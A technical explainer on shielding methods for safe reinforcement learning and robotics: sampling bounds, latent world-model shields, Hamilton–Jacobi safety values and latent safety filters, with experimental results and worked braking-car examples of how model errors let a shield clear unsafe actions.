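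The bound covers only sampling error. Suppose an action leads to a crash 30 per cent of the time, but the world model places the wall a metre too far away, so only 1 per cent of its rollouts crash. The estimated probability of safety will probably be within 0.1 of 0.99 with 185 rollouts, and within 0.01 of it with 18,445, but no number of rollouts will bring the estimate to the correct value, 0.70. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also proves a bound for learned models, but that bound requires four times as many rollouts and a small model error at every step.

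The confidence level also applies to one check at a time. With δ = 0.05, up to one check in twenty can be off by more than ε, and a shield that acts at every step makes thousands of checks in a run.

### Results on Atari games and in Safety Gym

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the method on five Atari games with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. For example, the rules forbade crashing in the racing game Enduro and losing energy or a life in KungFuMaster. One comparison agent was DreamerV3 without a shield or penalty. Another had no shield, but its training objective penalized violations and adjusted the penalty's weight automatically. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

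| Game | Violations, no protection | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no protection | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

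The reduction ranged from 21 per cent in Enduro to 97 per cent in KungFuMaster. In Enduro, Rainbow, an agent with neither a world model nor any protection, committed 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent. The penalty made results worse in two of the games.

The shield did not reduce the score by more than a trivial amount in any of the games, probably because an agent that avoids being hit lives longer and scores more. The individual figures deserve caution because each comes from a single run. The Seaquest score rose thirtyfold with the shield, but in the earlier experiment with DreamerV2, which used a somewhat different rule about surfacing, the shield had lowered the score. Even in the best case, the shielded agent committed more than 10,000 violations, because it had to learn the world model, the backup policy and the safety critics from scratch.

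Safety and success conflict more often in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which a vehicle has to reach a goal without entering unsafe regions. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applied the method to three of these tasks. The agent saw the scene through a camera and controlled the vehicle with two continuous values. With the shield alone, returns varied widely between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect this happened because the task policy kept proposing a route that the shield rejected, a deadlock that Banerjee and colleagues had observed with known models.

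Their remedy was to make the task policy account for safety during training. Normally, training makes an action more likely in proportion to the return G that follows it. The simplest variant replaces G with G − αGᶜ, where Gᶜ is the cost that follows the action and α sets its weight. A second variant also scales down G for any rollout that contains a violation, so that the policy doesn't learn from high-return but unsafe behaviour. A third scales G by the action's effect on the backup policy's chances of staying safe.

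With the simplest variant, the shielded agents committed 9,354, 29,720 and 11,423 violations in the three tasks, compared with 24,996, 52,157 and 28,639 for DreamerV3 with an automatically adjusted penalty and no shield. These are averages over five runs, and the differences are well outside the margins of error. The shielded agents also earned lower returns in all three tasks, but the difference was clear only in the hardest one, where they earned 10.6 and the unshielded agent earned 15.8. In a run ten times as long on the easiest task, the simplest variant's return declined slightly, while the returns of the other two variants came close to the unshielded agent's or matched it.

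A shield is supposed to work with any task policy. In these experiments it worked well only with a task policy that had already learned to avoid danger, so some of the improvement may be due to the penalty.

These results all date from 2021 to 2024, and research has since moved in several directions. In their 2026 overview of related work, Heck and colleagues describe methods that learn a safety model as an automaton while the policy trains, and others that revise the model as new data come in. Bethell and colleagues (2025) train a network to produce latent representations in which safe and unsafe state–action pairs are easy to tell apart. The 2026 work on recovery-based shielding uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. This addresses a weakness of the earlier shields, which treat the world model's predictions as correct. But Gaussian processes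 work poorly on inputs as large as camera images, for which Dreamer's latent states were useful.

### From a limit at each step to a limit on the whole run

Even with a perfect model, a limit on the risk of the next n steps doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose an agent faces the same small risk at every step, for a total of 10 per cent over any 30 steps. If Δ = 0.1, the estimates are exact and the threshold has no margin, every check succeeds, but the probability of surviving 900 steps is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. With the threshold of 0.99 from the Atari experiments, an agent could face a 26 per cent risk of failure over 900 steps.

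To keep the risk of the whole run below 10 per cent, the shield would have to limit the risk over each 30 steps to about 0.35 per cent. Estimating such a small risk to within 0.1 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 1.8 million rollouts according to Hoeffding's inequality. The shield could instead run about 850 rollouts and require all of them to be safe. If the true risk is at least 0.35 per cent, the probability of passing this test is at most 5 per cent. But the result then depends on whether the world model correctly represents an event that happens once in 300 rollouts, and the agent may have seen few such events during training.

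Dividing the total risk equally among the steps is also unnecessarily strict. Heck and colleagues ask how a shield can guarantee a limit on the whole run while blocking as little as possible. In one of their examples, the agent takes three steps. The last carries an unavoidable 0.1 risk of failure. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.1. If the limit for the run is 0.2, the agent can take one of the optional risks, for a total of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, but not both, which would give 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The risky action is therefore acceptable at the second step only if the agent chose the harmless one at the first, but a shield that considers only the current state has to treat both cases alike.

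One solution is for the shield to keep a running total of added risk. At each step, it calculates how much the chosen action raises the probability of failure above that of the safest action, multiplies the difference by the probability of having reached this point, and adds the result to the total. When the next action would take the total over the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions. Heck and colleagues call this shield *optimistic* because it assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible if chance had led it elsewhere.

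An agent can violate that assumption. In the example with two equally likely places, each offering a safe action and a fatal one, taking the fatal action in either place adds 0.5 to the overall probability of failure. With a limit of 0.5, the optimistic shield allows it in both, so an agent that always takes it is certain to fail. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the place the agent did not reach. It keeps the probability within the limit, but it blocks the fatal action in both places, even though allowing it in one would also have stayed within the limit.

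Heck and colleagues therefore have the shield decide in advance which risks to accept. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. Then it goes through a log of the agent's past choices, each stored with the history that led to it. For each choice, it calculates the highest probability of failure that any agent could reach if the shield allowed that choice too, and allows it only if that probability is within the limit. In the example, the shield allows the fatal action in whichever place comes first in the log and blocks it in the other.

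The shield can also extend its list while it is in use, but only between runs. If it did so during a run, it would accept the fatal action in whichever place the agent had just reached, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The experiments compared these shields with *δ-shields*, an established type that blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest alternative in the current state. In a drone delivery task with a failure limit of 20 per cent, an agent trained only for reward failed 24 per cent of the time without a shield. A δ-shield blocked nothing and left that rate unchanged. A classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk, prevented all failures but allowed only 21 per cent of the agent's actions. The shield built from a log allowed 66 per cent, and the failure rate was 20 per cent, exactly at the limit. The version that extends its list between runs allowed 54 per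 cent, and the failure rate was 16 per cent. In a power-management task with a failure limit of 1 per cent, the δ-shield again blocked nothing, and the agent failed 48 per cent of the time.

The largest of these tasks had about 87,000 states, and the shield had the exact probability of every transition, which it needed to calculate the worst case. Heck and colleagues suggest that their construction could also work with a learned or adapted safety model, but the guarantee would then hold only if the model's accuracy were formally guaranteed.

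## Replacing long rollouts with a learned safety value

The Atari shields described above look about 30 steps ahead. Looking further takes more computation and makes the predictions less accurate. A check with 512 rollouts of 15 steps takes 7,680 predictions, and doubling the horizon doubles that number. Accuracy falls because the model computes each step from its own previous prediction, so an early error affects every later step. The bound for learned models in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gets stricter as the horizon grows. To estimate the probability of safety over n steps to within ε, the model may misjudge the probability of any event in the next step by at most ε/n. With ε = 0.09, as in the Atari experiments, this allows an error of 0.006 per step over 15 steps and 0.003 over 30.

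A shield can avoid long rollouts by learning to estimate the risk beyond the steps it simulates. A *safety critic* estimates the risk after a short rollout ends, while a *safety value* replaces every simulated step after the first.

### Safety critics

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a neural network to estimate the discounted probability that a policy will fail. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. Their critic has to satisfy

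Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states s′ and the policy's next actions a′. In a failure state, Q is 1. In any other state, it is the average Q one step later, multiplied by the discount factor γ. If failure is certain in 30 steps and γ = 0.99, Q is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Training adjusts the network until the two sides agree on single recorded steps, so it needs no long rollouts. At run time, the method blocks actions whose Q is above a limit.

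The critic's safety estimate depends on the policy that produced the data. Early in training, a safe action may look dangerous because the untrained policy took an unsafe one afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it has already screened the actions.

The Atari shield doubles its lookahead to 30 steps by adding its critics' estimate of later costs to the cost of each 15-step rollout. It treats a violation as the end of the episode, because otherwise two violations far beyond step 30 could add up to as much cost as one within the first 30 steps. The shield trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because overestimated costs cause false alarms, but an estimate that is too low can lead the shield to clear an unsafe action.

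### The reachability equation

The safety value comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis*, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. It starts with a margin l(s), which is negative in failure states and positive outside them. For a car approaching a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will reach from state s onward if it acts as safely as it can.

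The car in the earlier example needs 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s. When the wall is 41 m away, l is 41 and V is 12.4, the distance that would remain after braking. When the wall is 27 m away, l is still positive at 27, but V is −1.6 because the car can no longer avoid a crash.

The smallest margin on a path is either the present margin or the smallest margin on the rest of the path, whichever is lower. The safest action is the one that leads to the next state with the highest value. Therefore

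V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the next state. The action that gives the maximum is the backup policy's action.

If V(s) is at least zero, the equation implies that some action leads to a state with at least as high a value. The backup policy can therefore keep V ≥ 0 forever. Bastani's shield needs a separately constructed invariant set and a simulated recovery to establish this. With an exact V, a shield only has to compute the next state and look up its value.

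Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, which is unsuitable here because a long safe period could outweigh a crash. Suppose one path has margins of 10, 10, −1 and 10, and another has margins of 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first path has the higher sum, 29 to 8, even though it contains a failure. Scoring each path by its minimum margin ranks the second path higher, by 2 to −1.

### Why training needs a discount

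Solving the reachability equation on a grid of states, like computing a shield in advance, is feasible only for small problems. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to approximate V by reinforcement learning instead.

Reinforcement learning starts with a guess for V, inserts it on the right-hand side of the equation above and uses the result as the next guess. This can give the wrong value. If a car is parked 5 m from a wall and the safest action is to stay there, the next state is the same as the current one, and the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. A guess that starts at −3 stays at −3, so the shield would treat the parked car as certain to crash.

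Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

For the parked car, the only solution is now V = 5. In general, each update multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot increase that difference. All guesses therefore converge to the same solution. An update with this property is called a *contraction*. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this property guarantees that the learning rule converges.

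The discount also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose the margin is 10 until an unavoidable failure in k steps, and −1 from then on. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 10 − 11γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive if the failure is ten or more steps away, so a shield with a threshold of zero would allow the action. With γ = 0.999, the same error occurs only if the failure is 96 or more steps away. Raising γ towards 1 during training therefore brings the solution closer to the true value.

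Learning can also be slow, because each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its balance and, in one task, avoid moving obstacles. They estimated the safety of a fixed walking policy rather than the safest possible one. The discounted one-step method classified 49 to 60 per cent of the states that led to failure as safe. Their method, which takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, up to 200, before relying on the network's estimate, misclassified 0.2 to 6.5 per cent of those states. On the physical robot, its error rates in two tasks were 20 and 31 per cent, compared with 45 and 72 per cent for the one-step method.

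### The latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied the reachability equation inside a learned world model. They wanted to prevent failures whose dynamics and margin are hard to write down, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Their *latent safety filter* replaces the state s with a latent state z and the function f with the world model. The margin l(z) comes from a classifier trained on observations that people or a program have labelled safe or unsafe.

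Once the world model and the classifier are ready, training proceeds as follows:

1. The program picks a recorded observation at random and encodes it. This ensures that the simulation starts from a latent state that corresponds to a real situation.
2. It simulates up to 25 steps in the world model. Longer rollouts would drift too far from the training data.
3. It uses the simulated steps to adjust V towards the right-hand side of the discounted equation, and the backup policy towards the actions with the highest value.
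4. It returns to the first step.

This training doesn't require the robot to act, so it causes no new failures. But the recordings must already include some failures, as with the earlier latent shields.

At run time, the shield encodes the current observation and predicts the next latent state ẑ′ for the proposed action. If V(ẑ′) > ε, it executes the action; otherwise, the backup policy acts. In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a physical robot to allow for numerical errors and delays. The robot ran 15 checks per second. The shield no longer simulates a long future at run time, but V is still trained on the world model's predictions, including their errors.

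If the world model's predictions are random, the equation averages V over the possible next states. The average can hide a rare disaster. If V is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, well above either threshold. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the lowest V among several samples as a more cautious alternative.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

The first test was a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle at a constant speed. Its state is only three numbers, so the researchers could compute the exact V on a grid for comparison. The latent safety filter received only a camera image and the car's heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. The filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. A shield trained with the true state and dynamics wrongly classified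 1.1 per cent as safe and 0.8 per cent as unsafe. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the latent filter's backup policy avoided it in 240 and the other shield's in 246.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, though it could touch or tilt them. In one recorded failure, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier's output became negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

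The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues ran it 50 times without a shield, with their filter, and with a safety critic of the kind Srinivasan and colleagues proposed. The critic used the same world model and classifier.

| Shield | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
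| Safety critic, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter safety critic was about as safe as the latent filter (11 failures compared with 10), but it prevented the robot from finishing most of its tasks.

The third test used a physical robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. When a person controlling the arm pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter overrode the movement, but it let the person lift the bag by its open end.

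The researchers then applied the filter to a policy that lifted the bag by the wrong end because it had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag. The filter reduced the number of runs in which sweets spilled from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. A policy trained on good demonstrations spilled a single sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder gave the M&M's bags familiar latent states even though the bags moved differently. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) later extended the method to steer away from situations where the model's predictions are unreliable.

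### When safe and unsafe situations share a latent state

A shield that uses only latent states must treat two situations alike if they have the same latent state. If an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the shield will be wrong about one of them, no matter how accurate its estimate of V is.

Sometimes the sensors don't capture the difference between safe and unsafe states. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The shield had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With an ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it always succeeded.

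In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can't show whether the bottle is full until rice spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the risk at below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model underestimated the risk in this way only once.

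The encoder can also discard a difference that the sensors do capture, because it is trained to predict accurately, and that training may do little to preserve what matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure the consequences. The method groups recorded actions, each labelled safe or unsafe, into *cells* of similar actions from similar latent states. The *overlap* is the proportion of safe actions that share a cell with at least one unsafe action.

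Suppose there are 100 safe actions. Cell A contains 50 safe actions and no unsafe ones, cell B contains 30 safe and one unsafe, and cell C contains 20 safe and 40 unsafe. The overlap is 50 per cent, because B and C, the cells with unsafe actions, contain 50 of the 100 safe actions. Mootz and colleagues prove that a shield with one decision per cell must refuse at least this proportion of the safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data. Such a shield has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, and therefore all the safe actions in B and C. A shield that refuses only those cells reaches the minimum.

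The overlap depends on cell size. A shield with a trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, though not for identical latent states and actions. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells.

Mootz and colleagues compared three shield designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. When a shield rejected an action, the ball braked. In the first design, the classifier used the latent state of an unchanged world model, as in the Skittles experiment. In the second, the safety labels also helped train the world model. The third design had a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

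To make the comparison fair, the researchers used *conformal calibration* to set each shield's threshold so that it would accept at most 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The classifier gives each action a danger score, and the shield refuses actions that score at or above the threshold. The researchers scored 598 unsafe actions held out of training and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 599 scores. The probability that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 11/599, or 1.8 per cent.

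| | Unchanged world model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The shield on the unchanged world model met the 2 per cent limit overall but accepted 15.3 per cent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. A shield can therefore meet an overall limit while missing a hazard that the latent state doesn't represent. Mootz and colleagues tested this directly with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which was visible in the camera images. The same action was safe in one scene of each pair and unsafe in the other. The shield on the unchanged world model was correct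 on both scenes in none of the pairs, the jointly trained one in 10 per cent, and the one with a separate encoder in 86 per cent.

Without a shield, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of the runs ended in contact with a wall and 11 per cent in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6 and 1 per cent. The other two designs reduced wall contacts further, to at most 1 per cent, but often stopped the ball before it reached the goal.

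These results come from one maze and one world model, and the 2 per cent limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to the actions a planner chooses. Besides low overlap, a latent state has to contain the relevant information in a form that the classifier can learn to use. The same type of classifier refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions when it received the exact positions and speeds from the simulator, compared with 16.1 per cent when it used the separate encoder.

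## How an inaccurate simulation makes an unsafe action look safe

In the braking example, the shield's model assumed a deceleration of 7 m/s². That figure was correct, so the car stopped 2.4 m from the wall. Now suppose the road is wet and the true deceleration is 6 m/s², but the model still uses 7.

The car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 41 m from the wall, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed for another half second. The simulation again predicts a stop within 38.6 m, so the shield passes the action. But braking on the wet road takes 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m in total, including the 10 m at constant speed. At the next check, 31 m from the wall, the shield rejects the proposed action and brakes, but the car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 31) ≈ 5.3 m/s. If it had braked at 41 m, it would have stopped 7.7 m short of the wall.

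The shield followed Bastani's method exactly. His proof requires a recoverable state at every step, but at 31 m the car's state was recoverable only in the model. The simulation was also slow to show the error. After half a second of braking, the car was 21.75 m from the wall at 17 m/s, and the simulation still predicted that it would stop 1.1 m short. Half a second later, the predicted gap was zero. The simulation first predicted a collision after a second and a half of full braking, when the shield had no better action available.

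### Why errors matter most near the boundary

At 20 m/s, the error changes the shield's decision only if the wall is between 38.6 and 43.3 m away. Closer than that, the real and simulated cars both crash, so the shield correctly rejects the action. Farther away, both stop in time, so the shield correctly passes it. A car that gets a pass at 50 m can still crash if the shield passes the action again half a second later, at 40 m, because that second pass makes the collision unavoidable.

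The real and simulated braking distances at speed v are v²/12 and v²/14, so the band of false clearances is v²/84 metres wide. Its width is 1.2 m at 10 m/s, 4.8 m at 20 m/s and 10.7 m at 30 m/s. If the task policy always proposes to hold 20 m/s, the car covers 10 m between checks, and a check falls inside the band on about 48 per cent of approaches.

An error in the other direction doesn't endanger the car. With a true deceleration of 8 m/s², the car would need only 35 m to stop, and the shield would raise false alarms between 35 and 38.6 m. A model whose errors average out to zero can still cause collisions, because false alarms in one place don't prevent the shield from approving unsafe actions in another.

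*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, calls an error *decision-critical* if it changes something on which a safe decision depends, such as whether a plan is feasible, which plan ranks as safest or which action the system takes. Using 7 instead of 6 changes which action the shield lets through at 41 m but not at 100 m, so by that test the error is decision-critical only at 41 m. The usual measures of a world model's accuracy average over all recorded situations and don't distinguish decision-critical errors from others. One study in the survey found that accurate next-step prediction and good control don't always occur together.

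### Why models are least accurate near failure

Models tend to be especially inaccurate close to failure, which widens the band of false clearances, because the recordings contain few failures. A competent robot seldom fails, engineers avoid failures that break equipment, and a working shield makes failures rarer still. A large dataset doesn't necessarily help. As Wang and colleagues point out, it can contain many images of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action in that scene.

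Seo and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025 with a simulated car that had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model learned from recordings of images and steering commands, but no recording showed the car entering the rectangle. The researchers then had the model simulate commands that would take the car into the rectangle. In the predicted images, the car reached the rectangle and then jumped to a safe place.

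A neural network produces a prediction for any input, and its predictions tend to resemble its training data. Here the training images always showed the car outside the purple region, so the network predicted that the car would be outside it. A shield that checks this rollout for failures finds only a brief entry into a region that was never labelled unsafe in its classifier's training data, followed by a safe state. The missing data therefore make both the prediction and the test for failure less reliable.

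The shield can't catch such a prediction by checking whether the predicted state resembles the training data, because the recordings often show the car in that place. The prediction is impossible because the car jumps there in a single step. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, the car travels at 1 m/s and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so it can't move more than 5 cm per step. To detect the problem, a test has to consider the state before the jump together with the action, because this combination is missing from the data.

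In one experiment, Seo and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 recordings that all stayed clear of the failure region, and trained safety values to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. The safety value correctly classified 56 per cent of the unsafe states when the test of familiarity used only the predicted latent state, and 87 per cent when it used the latent state and the action together. Both versions correctly classified at least 98 per cent of the safe states, so including the action added few false alarms.

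A few recorded failures may not be enough. In another experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data consisted of 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones, some of which could end in a collision. The expert always turned away near the boundary of the unsafe states, so the model had few examples of what happens when a car doesn't. An ordinary latent safety filter trained in this model classified unsafe states as safe. A robot with a good shield would collect similar data to the expert's.

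He and colleagues noticed something similar when they compared the world models of their grid-world agents. Each model predicted ten steps ahead from the same image and actions, and the latent-shield agent's model produced the most accurate images. Another agent, whose shield had access to the real simulator, never entered an unsafe cell. He and colleagues suggest that this made such cells hard for its model to represent. They also suggest that learning to predict violations may have improved the latent-shield agent's model. They compared the images by eye, so the result isn't conclusive.

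The same paper states that a shield with an inaccurate world model will label some safe states as unsafe and some unsafe states as safe. It offers no guarantee for the real environment, because safety there depends on how accurately the model captures the dynamics. In slides for a talk at Imperial College London, He and colleagues focus on false alarms and list overestimated violations as a drawback of the method. They introduced the shield gradually so that false alarms would not keep the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the model. When the shield wrongly clears an unsafe action, the agent does collect such data, but only through the failure that the shield was meant to prevent.

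### Do models trained on successes predict too much success?

Research on robot arms suggests that a model trained on few failures can wrongly predict success. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, describes a case where a robot failed to lift a milk carton. When the video model Wan2.2 was used to predict this attempt, it showed the robot grasping and lifting the carton cleanly, with nothing visibly wrong in the images. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model being trained mostly on successful attempts, which led it to generate the most common outcome.

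In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and ran the altered sequences in a simulator to find out which ones really failed. A world model trained further on the standard data for these tasks gave about 80 per cent of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5, which they counted as a prediction of success. They also used a physical arm to test a video model trained further only on successful demonstrations. For 27 of 30 failing sequences, its prediction was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

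In the simulated tasks, the model barely distinguished success from failure, rating successful sequences only 0.003 higher on average than failing ones. On another group of tasks, the same model gave low values to almost everything. It classified only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but 99 per cent of successes as failures. A shield based on such values would clear few unsafe actions but refuse nearly every useful one.

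Xu and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to the training data. If the recordings contain only one action for each situation, a model can predict every recorded outcome correctly without learning how another action would have changed it. In support of this, they found that training on additional sequences, including verified failures, reduced the optimism. The kind of failure mattered as well as the number. With equal numbers of failures, altered versions of successful recordings produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for failures from the robot's ordinary operation.

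These experiments concern failure to complete a task, and none involved a shield. Scarce failure data also don't always lead a model to predict success. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a world model that produced realistic failures, such as the robot stopping short of the target or drifting away after touching it, even though the model's final training used only successful demonstrations. But these were selected examples, and a realistic failure is useful to a shield only if the model predicts it for the actions that would really cause it.

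### How errors add up along a rollout

The braking car shows how quickly a small error can grow. In the first half second of braking on the wet road, the simulated car covers 9.125 m and the real car 9.25 m, a difference of 12.5 cm, or just over 1 per cent. But the simulated car is now also 0.5 m/s too slow, so the gap widens faster in the next half second. When the simulated car stops, the real one is 4.1 m farther on and still moving. On an open road, the real car would stop 4.8 m beyond the simulated one, a gap 38 times as large as after the first half second.

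*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* analyses how errors accumulate when outcomes are random. It measures the error of a single step by the *total variation distance* between the real and predicted distributions of next states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the probability of a crash in the next step is 3 per cent in reality and 1 per cent in the model, the distance is at least 0.02.

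If the distance is at most α in every state, the model's probability of staying safe for n steps differs from the true probability by at most nα. This is because we can run the real system and the model side by side from the same state, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. At each step, the two runs separate with probability at most α, so they separate within n steps with probability at most nα. If they don't separate, they pass through the same states, so either both fail or both stay safe.

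This explains the limit of ε/n per step for an n-step estimate that is accurate to within ε. For n = 15 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/15 ≈ 0.0067. This leaves no room for sampling error. If half of ε is set aside for that, the limit falls to 0.0033. (The paper uses ε/n for both errors together, because its proof puts the model's share at nα/2. This can't be correct in general: with n = 1, a model that is off by α about the next step can be off by the full α in its estimate.)

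The limit has to hold in every state, including states the system has never visited. The paper calls this assumption "quite strong" and suggests that accuracy in the safety-relevant states may be enough. But data on those states are scarce. Training a world model such as DreamerV3 reduces the difference between predicted and real latent states, but only on average over the recorded sequences.

For small worlds, the paper also calculates how many observations are enough to meet the limit. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, the formula gives about 2.3 million trials of each action in a given state when α = 0.0067 and the confidence level is 95 per cent. Fewer may be enough, but even a modest safety claim takes many trials. An action that fails 3 per cent of the time has nearly a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence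 that the risk is below 0.0067, an engineer would need about 450 trials from the same state without a failure.

Even a model that meets the limit can miss a failure whose probability is smaller than ε. Suppose the real system fails with probability 0.0067 at each step, and the model's only error is that it never predicts a failure. The total variation distance is 0.0067, which the limit allows. Over 15 steps, the real risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0067)¹⁵, or about 9.5 per cent, while every simulated run is safe. The error is within ε = 0.1, so the result holds. Guaranteeing an error below one in a thousand over 15 steps would require a model accurate to within 0.00007 at each step.

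The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. The braking example has no randomness, so after the first half second the model assigns probability 1 to a position 12.5 cm from the real one, and probability 0 to the real position. The total variation distance is therefore 1, its maximum, and the bound is uninformative. Yet the shield makes the right decision everywhere outside the band of false clearances.

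### How a safety value stores the error

Errors in a world model carry over to a safety value trained on its data. In the braking example, the learned value is 4.8 m too high at 20 m/s. When the wall is 31 m away, the learned value is 2.4 m but the true value is −2.3 m, so a shield that requires a value of at least zero would wrongly treat the situation as safe. Raising the threshold to 4.8 m would correct for the error at 20 m/s, but not at 30 m/s, where the learned value is 10.7 m too high.

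The reachability equation can also carry an error to states where the model is accurate. For example, suppose a car that can't stop or turn is on a ramp that ends in a drop. It passes through states A, B and C, which have margins of 3, 2 and 1, and then goes over the edge, where the margin is −1. Since the fall is unavoidable, the true safety value of all three states is −1.

Suppose the world model has never seen a car go over the edge, and it predicts that the car will jump from C to a parking space with a safety value of 5. Leaving out the discount, the equation gives

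V(C) = min{1, 5} = 1
V(B) = min{2, V(C)} = 1
V(A) = min{3, V(B)} = 1

One wrong transition has made three doomed states look safe. On a longer ramp, it would do the same to every state from which the car must pass through C. If the shield compared its one-step predictions with what really happens at A and B, it would find no error, because the error appears only after C, when the car is already falling. Where the car has a choice of actions, the equation uses the one with the highest value, so a state looks safe if the simulation wrongly predicts that one action avoids a crash, even if it correctly predicts that all the others lead to one.

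The backup policy learns from the same simulated steps, so it can learn an escape that works only in the model. The shield may then correctly reject an action but replace it with a dangerous manoeuvre. Seo and colleagues observed this in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull a block out of a stack. The latent safety filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and then proposed such actions itself.

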